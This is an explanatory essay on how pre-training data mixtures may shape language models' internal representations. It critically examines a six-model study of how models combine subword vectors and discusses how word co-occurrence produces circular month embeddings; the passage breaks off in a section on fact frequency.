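# How pre-training data mixtures may shape the internal representations of language models, and why undisclosed mixtures make this hard to test

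## Data mixtures and internal representations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of its training. During this stage, the network processes a corpus that is often trillions of word-pieces long, while an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The corpus usually combines several domains, or categories of text, such as web pages, program code or encyclopedia articles. The data mixture is the set of these domains and the share of training that comes from each.

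A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called its internal representation. Two models with nearly the same design sometimes represent the same word in clearly different ways, and one proposed explanation is that they were trained on different data mixtures. This is plausible but hard to test, because many developers do not publish their mixtures and outsiders can at best estimate them from the finished model.

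### Predicting the next token

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, and tokenizers differ in how they do this. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose a training document reads "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome", and the model assigns "Rome" a probability of 0.25 given the preceding words. Its loss on that token is −log₂(0.25), or 2 bits. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 1 bit. The training algorithm, or optimizer, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on more text.

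A language model encodes information about Rome, such as the fact that it is a city, only because doing so reduced the loss on the training text, or as a side effect of something else that did. This is the basic reason to expect the training text to affect the model's internal representations.

### The mixture as a set of weights

In their survey of the field, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write a mixture as a list of weights k₁, k₂, …, kₙ, one per domain. No weight is negative and they sum to one. Each weight is the probability that a training sample comes from that domain, so the distribution of text that the model learns from is the weighted sum of the domain distributions:

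P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ

The average loss splits in the same way, into k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + kₙLₙ, where L₁ is the average loss on the first domain. The optimizer's adjustment also splits this way. All domains affect the same parameters, and a domain's weight determines how strongly it affects them.

Developers can keep the mixture weights constant or change them during training. A common default is proportional sampling, which weights each domain by how much text it contains. Actual mixtures vary a good deal. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four, including C4, which is cleaned web text with no code or mathematics, and SmolLM3's first-stage data, which is 15% code and mathematics combined.

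A training run of one trillion tokens might use 80% web text, 15% code and 5% encyclopedia articles. If the developer doubles the encyclopedia's weight to 10% without lengthening the run, the extra 50 billion encyclopedia tokens must replace web text, code or some of both.

| Tokens seen, in billions | Web | Code | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Doubled, others shrink in proportion | 758 | 142 | 100 |
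| Doubled at the expense of web text | 750 | 150 | 100 |
| Doubled at the expense of code | 800 | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, the model trains on a third less code and more encyclopedia articles. If it then represents some words differently, we can't tell from this run which of the two changes was responsible. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians know this problem from recipes and chemical formulations, where the shares must sum to one, so nobody can interpret the effect of one ingredient independently of the rest.

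The new run also repeats the encyclopedia more often. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, compute the number of passes over a domain as total tokens times the domain's weight, divided by the domain's size. If the encyclopedia holds 10 billion tokens, the original run makes five passes over it and the new run makes ten. The paper cites earlier work in which up to about four passes were as useful as fresh text, with diminishing returns after that. The second fifty billion encyclopedia tokens therefore probably help less than the first.

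### Layers and internal representations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text through a stack of layers. The model first looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each token. Each layer then adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling, the vector h after layer ℓ is

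h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP term, which comes from a small network inside the layer, transforms the information already at that position. A token's vector h at a given layer is its internal representation at that layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies h by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary.

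A representational strategy is a systematic way of encoding or combining information in these vectors. For instance, one model might give a whole word a vector close to the sum of the vectors of its two halves, while another might not. Detecting such a strategy takes care because the individual numbers in a vector rarely mean anything on their own. Researchers use a few methods, not all of which detect the same kind of difference.

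A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict a number's last digit (its remainder on division by ten) from its embedding. If a probe succeeds on numbers it was not fitted to, the embedding contains the digit in an easily readable form, but the model does not necessarily use it. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method's limitations in *Probing Classifiers*, and Barez and colleagues recommend a control in which researchers fit the probe to random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels as on the real ones, its success reveals little about the model.

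Procrustes alignment measures how closely two sets of vectors match after one is rotated or reflected. A toy model with two numbers per vector might place "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0, 1) and "car" at (−1, 0), while a second model places them at (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). No word has the same coordinates in both, but a quarter turn carries the first set onto the second, so the arrangement is the same. If the second model instead placed "car" at (0, 0.9), close to its "cat", no rotation or reflection would match the two sets. With real vectors, researchers take pairs xᵢ and yᵢ, the two models' vectors for the same word, and find the rotation or reflection W that minimizes the sum of ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖². This problem has an exact solution. They then apply W to the first model's vectors for words not used in the fitting and count how often the nearest vector in the second model is the one for the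 same word.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer, as if it were the last one, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the vector at "Tower" in layer 20. But a middle layer may not store information in the format that the unembedding expects. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the lens biased toward some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. So when two models give different readings at layer 20, they may hold different information, or they may hold the same information but one stores it in a format closer to its output.

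A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that researchers train to approximate each of a model's vectors, h, using a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where D is the dictionary and most entries of z are zero. Ideally, each feature matches something recognizable. For example, one might respond to "bank" in passages about finance and another to "bank" beside a river, while a smaller dictionary might have one feature for both. However, Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders with the same design and training data but different random starts often share fewer than half their features. Finding different dictionaries in two language models is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the models differ.

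A probe can do equally well on two models even when no rotation can align their vectors. The models then hold the same information in different arrangements. Any claim that two models "represent words differently" should therefore state how the difference was measured.

### The hypothesis

In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) compared how six open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) combine word-pieces and found that the models fall into three groups. Because the models have similar architectures and training methods, the researchers hypothesized that "the main factor" behind the grouping is the pre-training data and its mixture. They added that they could not draw a definite conclusion because these details are not fully disclosed.

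This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how thoroughly other explanations have been ruled out. A representation depends on at least the training data, the architecture, the tokenizer, the optimizer, the length of training and the random seed, which is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Models from different developers usually differ in several of these factors at once. Any factor that differs along with the data and could explain the result instead is a confound.

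Any effect of training data has to be distinguished from chance variation between training runs, which is not negligible. In one set of 300-million-parameter models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation in final loss of 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Either source alone therefore produced nearly as much variation as both together. These differences in loss are small, but other measures can vary widely even when loss does not. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracies of 1.3-billion-parameter models vary greatly from seed to seed, even with the data and their order fixed.

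Whether data explains most of the difference also depends on which models are compared. Among models that share one architecture, architecture explains none of the difference, so data explains a larger share. In a group with more varied architectures, architecture may explain more than data. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on identical text, so data could not explain any difference between the two. Their probe could read the last digit of a number from the transformer's embeddings but did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

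It helps to separate three versions of the hypothesis, because the evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The weak version of the claim is that changing the training text, with everything else held fixed, changes a model's representations more than changing the seed does. This is very likely true. In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on different mixtures, and the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, ranged from 33.0 to 43.4. *Physics of Language Models* found HellaSwag scores relatively stable across seeds, so a ten-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. However, the scores measure output, so they don't show which layers changed or how. A controlled pre-training experiment (one that trains models from scratch and varies a single factor) would count against the weak version if models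 trained on very different text differed no more than models trained on the same text with different seeds, whichever method of comparing representations the researchers used.

The strong version holds that, within a stated group of models, differences in training text cause most of the differences in representations. Peng and colleagues proposed this version for their six models. One could test it on two models by training each architecture on the other model's corpus, with several seeds apiece. If the representations follow the architecture rather than the corpus, the strong version is false for that pair. The same kind of swap can test tokenizers and optimizers. Comparing released models is cheaper but gives weaker evidence. Two models with nearly equal mixtures and very different representations would count against the hypothesis, but a defender could reply that "web text" at one company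 consists of different documents from "web text" at another. Barez and colleagues argue that the strongest evidence of data's effects would come from controlled manipulation of the data, which researchers seldom attempt at realistic scale because of the cost.

The mixture version is that the proportions of the data matter, as well as which texts are present. This version and the strong version do not imply each other. Data could be the main cause through the choice and filtering of documents alone, with proportions making little difference. Proportions could also have a real effect that is small compared with the effect of architecture.

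The best reason to take the mixture version seriously comes from an experiment on memorization. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and varied only the biographies' share. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when that share was between 10% and 25%, and recall rose steadily only once the share passed 30%. More training did not make up for a low share. At 20%, a model that had seen each biography about 3,000 times still recalled almost none of them. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model has limited capacity, and it lowers its total loss most by using that capacity for web text until the biographies are common enough. The same texts were present throughout, so the proportions must have made the difference. But recall is again an output, not a direct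 measure of internal representations, and invented biographies are an unusually clean case.

The claim that mixture proportions shape representations would be weakened if models trained on the same pool of documents in different proportions had representations that differed no more than those of models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds. Every domain would need a weight above zero so that none disappears. The experiment would also have to account for repetition, since giving a domain a larger share of training means more passes over its documents when the pool is fixed. Researchers could avoid this by using pools large enough that no run exhausts them.

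## The six-model comparison that led to the hypothesis

A tokenizer may keep the word "limit" whole or split it into "li" and "mit". In a study presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Peng and colleagues asked how a model's vector for a whole word relates to its vectors for the two pieces. If a model builds words from pieces in some regular way, simple arithmetic on the vectors for "li" and "mit" should give the vector for "limit". This worked at every layer in some models but stopped working almost immediately in others. The researchers proposed that training data was the main reason for the difference.

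### How the study compared pieces with words

The researchers started from a benchmark of more than 577,000 English words, labeled by how each word is formed. They kept the 3,432 words that all six models store as a single token and can also build from two tokens in their vocabularies. Of these, 2,316 are root words, such as "dog" and "progress", which have no smaller meaningful parts. The other 1,116 are non-root words, such as "prepared", "intensive" and "hotpot". Some words can be split in several ways, such as "numeric", which can be "n" + "umeric", "num" + "eric" or "numer" + "ic". The researchers therefore ran each experiment three times and picked a split at random each time.

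The six models come from five families: Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 9B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, and Falcon-7B from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. The main experiments used versions that the developers had also trained to follow instructions.

For each model, the researchers fed in a whole word by itself and recorded its vector at every layer. They then did the same for each piece separately, so "li" and "mit" never appeared in the same input. They combined the two pieces' vectors in three ways: adding them, multiplying them number by number, and taking the absolute difference.

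The sum of two vectors can be related to the whole word's vector without being equal to it, so the researchers used Procrustes alignment. Let each column of a matrix X be the summed vector for one word, and let the same column of Y be that word's whole-word vector. The best rotation or reflection is then:

W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖, over all W with WᵀW = I

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The exact solution comes from a standard factorization, the singular value decomposition. If YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, then W* = UVᵀ. (The paper describes words as rows, but its formula needs them as columns.)

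The researchers fitted W on 2,745 words and applied it to the sums for the remaining 687. For each of these test words, they found the whole-word vector closest in direction to the mapped sum. Precision@1 is the share of test words for which this was the correct word's vector. With 687 candidates, random guessing would score about 0.15%.

A high score means that the summed vectors are arranged relative to one another much as the whole-word vectors are. It does not show that the model itself adds vectors when it reads a split word. The matrix sizes also imply a weakness in the fit that Peng and colleagues do not discuss. A vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so 2,745 training words cannot determine the whole rotation. They leave at least 1,351 dimensions unconstrained, and at least 1,799 in Falcon-7B, whose vectors have 4,544 numbers. A model could therefore lose some points because its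 test words vary in directions that the training words did not cover.

### The three groups

Addition beat multiplication and absolute difference in every model. Its performance and the layers where it worked varied enough that Peng and colleagues sorted the models into three groups.

| Models | Match when the model reads the pieces separately | Match when it reads them together | Information about word length |
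|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 | High throughout, especially in the first and last layers | Similar pattern, generally higher | Fairly stable |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | Good in early layers, falls in later ones | Higher in later layers | Fades in the middle layers, then returns |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate at the embedding, then falls almost at once | High in the middle layers | Fades faster than in the other models |

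Non-root words matched better than root words in all six models, as one would expect if addition reflects meaning. The pieces of a non-root word like "hotpot" can contribute to its meaning, while "li" and "mit" contribute nothing obvious to the root word "limit".

The researchers also fitted two probes to the vectors. The first classified words as root or non-root. Its weighted F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was above 80% in every model. The random baseline was about 56%, the score from randomly guessing "root" for 67.5% of the words, the actual share of root words. The probe did nearly as well on the sums as on the whole-word vectors, so the sums keep this information even in layers where the alignment fails. But because the probe did well in all six models, it does not help to separate the groups.

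The second probe predicted a word's length in characters, with the answer rounded to a whole number. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and partly recovered at the end. The shape of this curve differed by group. The stated baseline of 3.5% is low, because always guessing the most common length would do better unless the words came in nearly thirty different lengths.

The length curves may also partly reflect how the researchers fitted the probe. They made three passes over the data in batches of eight, or only about 1,000 small updates. Such a short fit is sensitive to the scale of the vectors, which differs a good deal between models and layers. Solving the linear regression exactly would have avoided this problem. Nobody has shown that the fitting method changed the grouping.

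The researchers based the grouping on the shapes of the curves, which they judged by eye. The error bands show how much the scores vary with the choice of split, but not how much they vary between random seeds, because each model has only one training run.

In a further experiment, each model read both pieces together, so that the vector for "mit" could include information from "li". The researchers again added the two vectors and compared the sum with the vector for the whole word read alone. The match improved in all six models, and in the middle layers of the Llama models it went from almost none to high. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models combine pieces through two mechanisms. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the vectors can be added even when the model read the pieces separately. Llama has to process the pieces in the same context first, which the researchers suggest may indicate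 more memorization.

This result narrows the difference that needs explaining. All six models can form a representation close to that of the whole word when they process its pieces in order, as they do in ordinary text. The groups differ most clearly when the models process pieces in isolation.

### From the groups to the training data

Instruction training could have caused the differences, so Peng and colleagues repeated the alignment experiment on the base models, which had not yet gone through that stage. The same three groups appeared, with slightly lower scores. The researchers concluded that the patterns form during pre-training.

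This control makes instruction training an unlikely cause. But the cause could still be the base model's architecture, tokenizer, optimizer settings, training length or data. To single out data, the researchers relied on a further premise, "the similarities in model architecture and training paradigms across these LLMs". They therefore hypothesized that data is the main factor, but incomplete disclosure kept them from confirming it. In their limitations section, they are even more cautious and say only that data "may play a role".

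Separate experiments give some reason to suspect data before architecture. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports results for one-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens each. Replacing an older mixed corpus, The Pile, with the Falcon team's filtered web text raised the average benchmark score from 57.8 to 59.8. Replacing a standard architecture with Falcon's, on The Pile, lowered it from 57.8 to 56.6, which the team attributes mostly to the smaller number of parameters. Results like these give developers good reason to focus on data, but a design change can alter a model's vectors considerably while leaving its benchmark scores almost unchanged.

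### What is public about the six models

Readers can check the premise that the models have similar architectures against their published details. Most of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma entries below follow the appendix of *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026). The models appear in the order of the study's three groups.

| Model | Training tokens | Disclosed mixture | Training objective |
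|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Next token |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | Mostly English web text, code, mathematics and science articles; no shares given | Next token, with distillation from a larger model |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 trillion | 79% English web, 7% books, 6% conversations, 3% code, 3% French web, 2% technical text | Next token |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 trillion | Emphasis on knowledge, code and mathematics; no shares given | Next token |
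| Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | 15.6 trillion | 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual | Next token |

Data mixture shares are public only for Falcon and Llama, and their categories do not match. Llama's "general knowledge" category could include web pages, books and encyclopedia articles, which Falcon's developers count separately.

The study's figures for Falcon need correcting. Peng and colleagues reproduce a table from the Falcon report that lists 2,700 billion tokens of English web text, more than Falcon-7B's entire training run. Almazrouei and colleagues designed that mixture for a run of 3,500 billion tokens, the length used for the largest model, Falcon-180B. They say they used the same percentages for the 7B model, but that model's own documentation, TII's *Falcon-7B*, gives slightly different ones, which the table above uses. The main difference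 is in non-English web text, which makes up 8% of the mixture in the report, from several European languages, and 3% in the documentation, all of it French. This difference is too small to affect the study's argument much, but it shows that even a well-documented model can have two published mixtures.

Percentages also understate the difference in quantity. Code is 3% of Falcon-7B's training data and 17% of Llama 3's, less than six times as much, but Llama 3 trained on almost sixty times as many code tokens (about 2.65 trillion against 45 billion). If the amount of code affects how a model represents word-pieces, comparing mixtures alone would miss most of the difference.

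Gemma 2 9B was trained by distillation, which is another complication. In distillation, a smaller model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to all possible next tokens, rather than only to predict the token that actually follows. Those probabilities depend on the teacher's own training data, so even a complete list of the text used to train Gemma 2 9B would not account for all the data that shaped it.

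### How similar the designs are

All six models are transformers of roughly the same size that predict text from left to right. The premise is correct in that broad sense, but the models differ more in their details.

| Model | Vocabulary | Shared embeddings | Normalization | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 256,000 | Yes | Once per layer, at the start | 32 heads share 8 key-value sets |
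| Gemma 2 9B | 256,000 | Yes | Before and after attention, before and after the MLP | Heads share key-value sets; layers alternate between nearby text and the full text |
| Falcon-7B | 65,024 | Yes | Once per layer, at the start | 71 heads share 1 key-value set |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 152,000 | No | Before attention and before the MLP | Heads share key-value sets |
| Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | About 128,000 | No | Before attention and before the MLP | Heads share 8 key-value sets |

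A model with shared embeddings uses one matrix both to look up the vector for an input token and to score possible output tokens. Normalization rescales vectors to a standard size to keep the numbers in a workable range. Attention is split into parallel "heads", each of which extracts different information from the earlier text. A key-value set stores the information from earlier tokens that a head can use, and sharing a set between heads saves memory.

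Aya Expanse's parameter count confirms the entry for its embeddings, which are shared. Cohere For AI's published configuration has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 256,000. With those dimensions, the model would have 8.03 billion parameters if its embeddings were shared and 9.08 billion if they were not. The model's page, Cohere Labs' *aya-expanse-8b*, lists 8.03 billion. Documentation for EasyDeL, a separate software library, also lists shared embeddings as the default for Cohere's models.

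No single column of either table matches the study's three groups. Llama and Qwen2.5 share a type of normalization, as do Aya Expanse and Falcon, but the study puts the models in each pair in different groups. Falcon's attention differs from that of all the other models, yet the study groups it with Qwen2.5. Shared embeddings don't fit the groups either. They tie the last layers to the same set of vectors as the first, which might explain why Aya Expanse and Gemma 2 match well at both ends, but Falcon also shares its embeddings and its match is in the later layers.

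Vocabulary size comes closest to explaining the differences between the models. Aya Expanse and Gemma 2 share the largest vocabulary size, and the two Llama models have identical vocabularies. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits text into fewer pieces, so a fragment such as "umeric" occurs as a separate token in fewer contexts, and the model may be less likely to learn several uses for it. This mechanism is plausible but speculative. Vocabulary size also does not explain why Falcon, with 65,024 tokens, behaves like Qwen2.5, with more than twice as many, while Llama, whose vocabulary size is between theirs, behaves differently.

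Peng and colleagues chose these six models because their vocabularies overlap the most, and they note that all six tokenizers use the same basic algorithm and give quite similar results. But the 3,432 test words are the ones on which the vocabularies agree. The models also learned from many other words, which their tokenizers may have split quite differently.

The known details of the training data do not fit the groups well either. Falcon-7B was trained mostly on English web pages, with little code. Qwen2.5 was trained on twelve times as many tokens, with an emphasis on code and mathematics, so its data seems more like Llama's. Aya Expanse is a multilingual model, while Gemma 2's data is mostly English. The undisclosed shares could still reveal some similarity within each pair, but the facts published so far give no reason to expect one.

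Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 also should not count as two independent cases. Hu and colleagues describe them as having the same architecture, amount of training data and data mixture, and list the same score for both on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The two models should therefore behave alike whether the cause is data, architecture or tokenizer. That leaves five cases, which the study sorts into two pairs and a single model. Five models can be grouped this way in only fifteen ways, so any unrelated property that also forms two pairs and a single has a one in fifteen chance of matching the study's groups exactly. Someone who checks enough properties of the data or the design will probably find a match by chance.

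The argument by elimination therefore fails at its first step. The models' designs differ in several ways that could affect word vectors, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the data. Data may still matter, but isolating its effect would take controlled pre-training experiments.

### Words at the start of a text

The measurement also has a problem. The study fed each word to the model alone, and many transformers treat the first token of a text unusually. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in the first token's vector can be enormous. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, an earlier Meta model, the largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. These "massive activations" appeared at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. The model's predictions collapsed when the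 researchers set these activations to zero, but were as good as before when they replaced them with their average values, so the activations carry almost no information about the particular input.

A small example shows why this matters for the subword study. Suppose that "cat" has the vector (0, 1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. If the model changes the first number in both to 1,000, the similarity rises to 0.999999. A search for the nearest vector then depends on tiny differences in similarity that rounding can erase.

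Several of the six models are known to differ in how their massive activations behave. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced these activations in Llama 3 8B to layer 2 of 32. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which draws mainly on the Llama and Qwen families, found that normalization turns the tokens that have them into nearly constant inputs for the next calculation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that massive activations keep a stable direction once they form, which makes the representations less diverse.

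In Gemma 2 9B, however, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found massive activations only when the text began with a start marker, a special token that many models expect before the first word. The marker takes the first position, so an isolated word comes second. In Falcon-7B, some massive activations occurred on ordinary words, not only on the first token or punctuation.

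This suggests an explanation for part of the grouping that Peng and colleagues do not consider. Llama's match drops right after the embedding, about where its massive activations appear, while Gemma 2, which may not distort an isolated word at all, keeps its match throughout. If this explanation is right, some of the contrast between the two models comes from how they treat the start of a text and has little to do with how they combine pieces.

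The start-of-text effect seems to depend strongly on model design. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed normalization layers from GPT-2 models, and the first token's vector became similar in size to the others. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), moving the normalization step changed where the massive activations appeared. They were present just before that step but absent from the vector passed to the next layer. Owen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, so differences between the models could not have come from the data. Replacing the normalization layers with a different function, along with some changes to the starting parameters, reduced the largest activation from 1,416 to 47.

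Oh and colleagues go further and infer that the pre-training dataset does not significantly influence whether massive activations emerge, because successive Llama versions trained on different data all depend on them. This evidence is weaker because those versions also share most of their architecture. The argument from the six models has the same flaw, with the roles of data and design swapped.

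Some of the study's own results count against the start-of-text explanation. The root-word probe worked at every layer of both Llama models, so their vectors for isolated words cannot have been practically identical. The experiment in which the model read both pieces together provides stronger evidence. In Llama's middle layers, those sums matched well with the vectors for whole words that the model had still read alone, so the whole-word vectors must have contained enough information to tell the words apart. The Qwen2.5 results also count against the explanation. If its vectors were distorted in the same way as Llama's, we would expect its match to fall early too, but it does not. There are no comparable measurements for Aya Expanse.

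Much depends on whether Peng and colleagues put a start marker before each word, which they do not report. Standard software adds one automatically for some models and not for others, so the same code could have placed the word first in one model and second in another. Repeating the experiment with a few neutral words in front of every input would show how much this difference matters, and would require no new training.

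Hu and colleagues did place words in sentences, such as "Thinking of the following concept: w.", but they did so to compare which words are similar in each model. They scored the agreement between models from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at corresponding layers, and agreement was largely stable even for pairs with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Those two models are in different groups in the subword study. The findings are compatible, since models can agree on how whole words relate and still differ in how isolated pieces relate to words. But this agreement limits what the three groups can mean, because Llama and Gemma 2 differ in a specific operation on word-pieces while sharing much of their overall arrangement of words.

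## How the frequency of words and topics shapes their representation

The six-model comparison could not isolate the effect of training data, but other research links properties of the text to properties of a model's vectors. Which words appear near each other affects how a model arranges their vectors. How often a fact appears affects whether the model encodes it in a simple, regular way. Vectors also have limited room, so common topics can crowd out rare ones. A developer who changes the data mixture simultaneously changes which words appear together, how often each fact appears, and how common each topic is.

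### Words that appear together

In language models, the vectors for the twelve months often form a circle. The circle appears when researchers plot the vectors along the two directions in which they vary most, with January next to both February and December. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this circle to how often the months appear together in text.

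Their theory covers word embedding models such as word2vec. These are older, simpler systems that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words in the corpus consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the probabilities of the individual words. The researchers measure the association between the two words as

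Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is 0 if the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. It is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), a standard measure called pointwise mutual information. Training gives the words vectors whose dot products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. (To find a dot product, multiply the corresponding numbers in two vectors and add up the results.)

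The association between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, have about the same association as June and August. Each row of the matrix of these associations is therefore the row above it, shifted by one place. An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern of values that the matrix multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue. When the rows of a matrix shift in this way, its eigenvectors are always waves.

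The four seasons make a small example. Suppose the row for winter is (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn. Winter then has a positive association with spring and autumn, and appears with summer only as often as chance predicts. For a cycle of n items whose first row is (c₀, c₁, c₂, …), the wave that rises and falls k times around the cycle has the eigenvalue

λₖ = c₀ + c₁cos(2πk/n) + c₂cos(4πk/n) + …

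With four seasons, this gives:

- λ₀ = 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2
- λ₁ = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1
- λ₂ = 1 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0
- λ₃ = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1

The two waves with eigenvalue 1 are a cosine and a sine of the same speed. Scaling each wave to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the seasons' coordinates:

| Season | Constant (λ = 2) | Cosine (λ = 1) | Sine (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
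| Winter | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Summer | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

One column is the same for every season, and the other two space the seasons evenly around a circle. The dot products between seasons reproduce the original matrix. For example, winter and spring give 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5, and winter and summer give 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

With months, the association in Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with distance in time, which gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues. The once-a-year cosine and sine dominate, so the months form a circle, and faster waves bend it slightly into a saddle. Historical years do not repeat, and for them the same reasoning predicts an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and also in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.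 The theory is less exact about the absolute size of the waves, because real text violates one of its simplifying assumptions. (Models also use waves to represent numbers, where the tokenizer and optimizer may matter too.)

Some departures from these smooth shapes come from the corpus. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. "May" sits off the circle because it is also a verb, although in Gemma this distortion fades if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. Other departures come from the tokenizer. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into single digits, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar vectors.

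The researchers then tested how much the circle depends on the months appearing together. They set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the deleted associations.

This works because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. A model with far fewer dimensions than words keeps only the strongest patterns in M, and the yearly wave is strong because so many words share it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues prove that the yearly wave's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number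 of seasonal words. Deleting the months' co-occurrences with each other changes only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, so the effect of the deletion shrinks to nothing as seasonal words are added.

Many changes to the mixture should therefore leave the circle intact. Suppose a developer replaces half of an all-prose corpus with code that contains no month names. The probabilities of each month and each pair of months halve. The ratio Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) then doubles for every pair, which adds the same constant to each logarithm. In the seasons table, only the column that is the same for every season would change.

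A mixture could do more damage if words follow different patterns in its domains. For example, "beach" goes with August in British text and January in Australian text. An equal mixture of the two would largely cancel the word's yearly pattern, so the word could no longer help to place the months. The proof does not rule out effects like this, because it covers changes to a fixed number of entries and a new mixture changes nearly all entries. Concepts that depend on a few specialized domains are probably more sensitive to the mixture than months, which appear almost everywhere.

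### How often a fact appears

Association is a relative measure, so two rare words can be strongly associated even if they appear together only ten times in the whole corpus, which may be too few examples for a model to learn from. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how the absolute number of times words appear together affects how models represent facts such as "the capital of France is Paris".

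They used linear relational embeddings. Let s be a model's vector for the subject, "France", at a middle layer, and let o be the final vector from which the model predicts the object, "Paris". Many layers of nonlinear computation lie between the two. For some relations, however, one matrix W and one offset b approximate the result for nearly every subject:

o ≈ βWs + b

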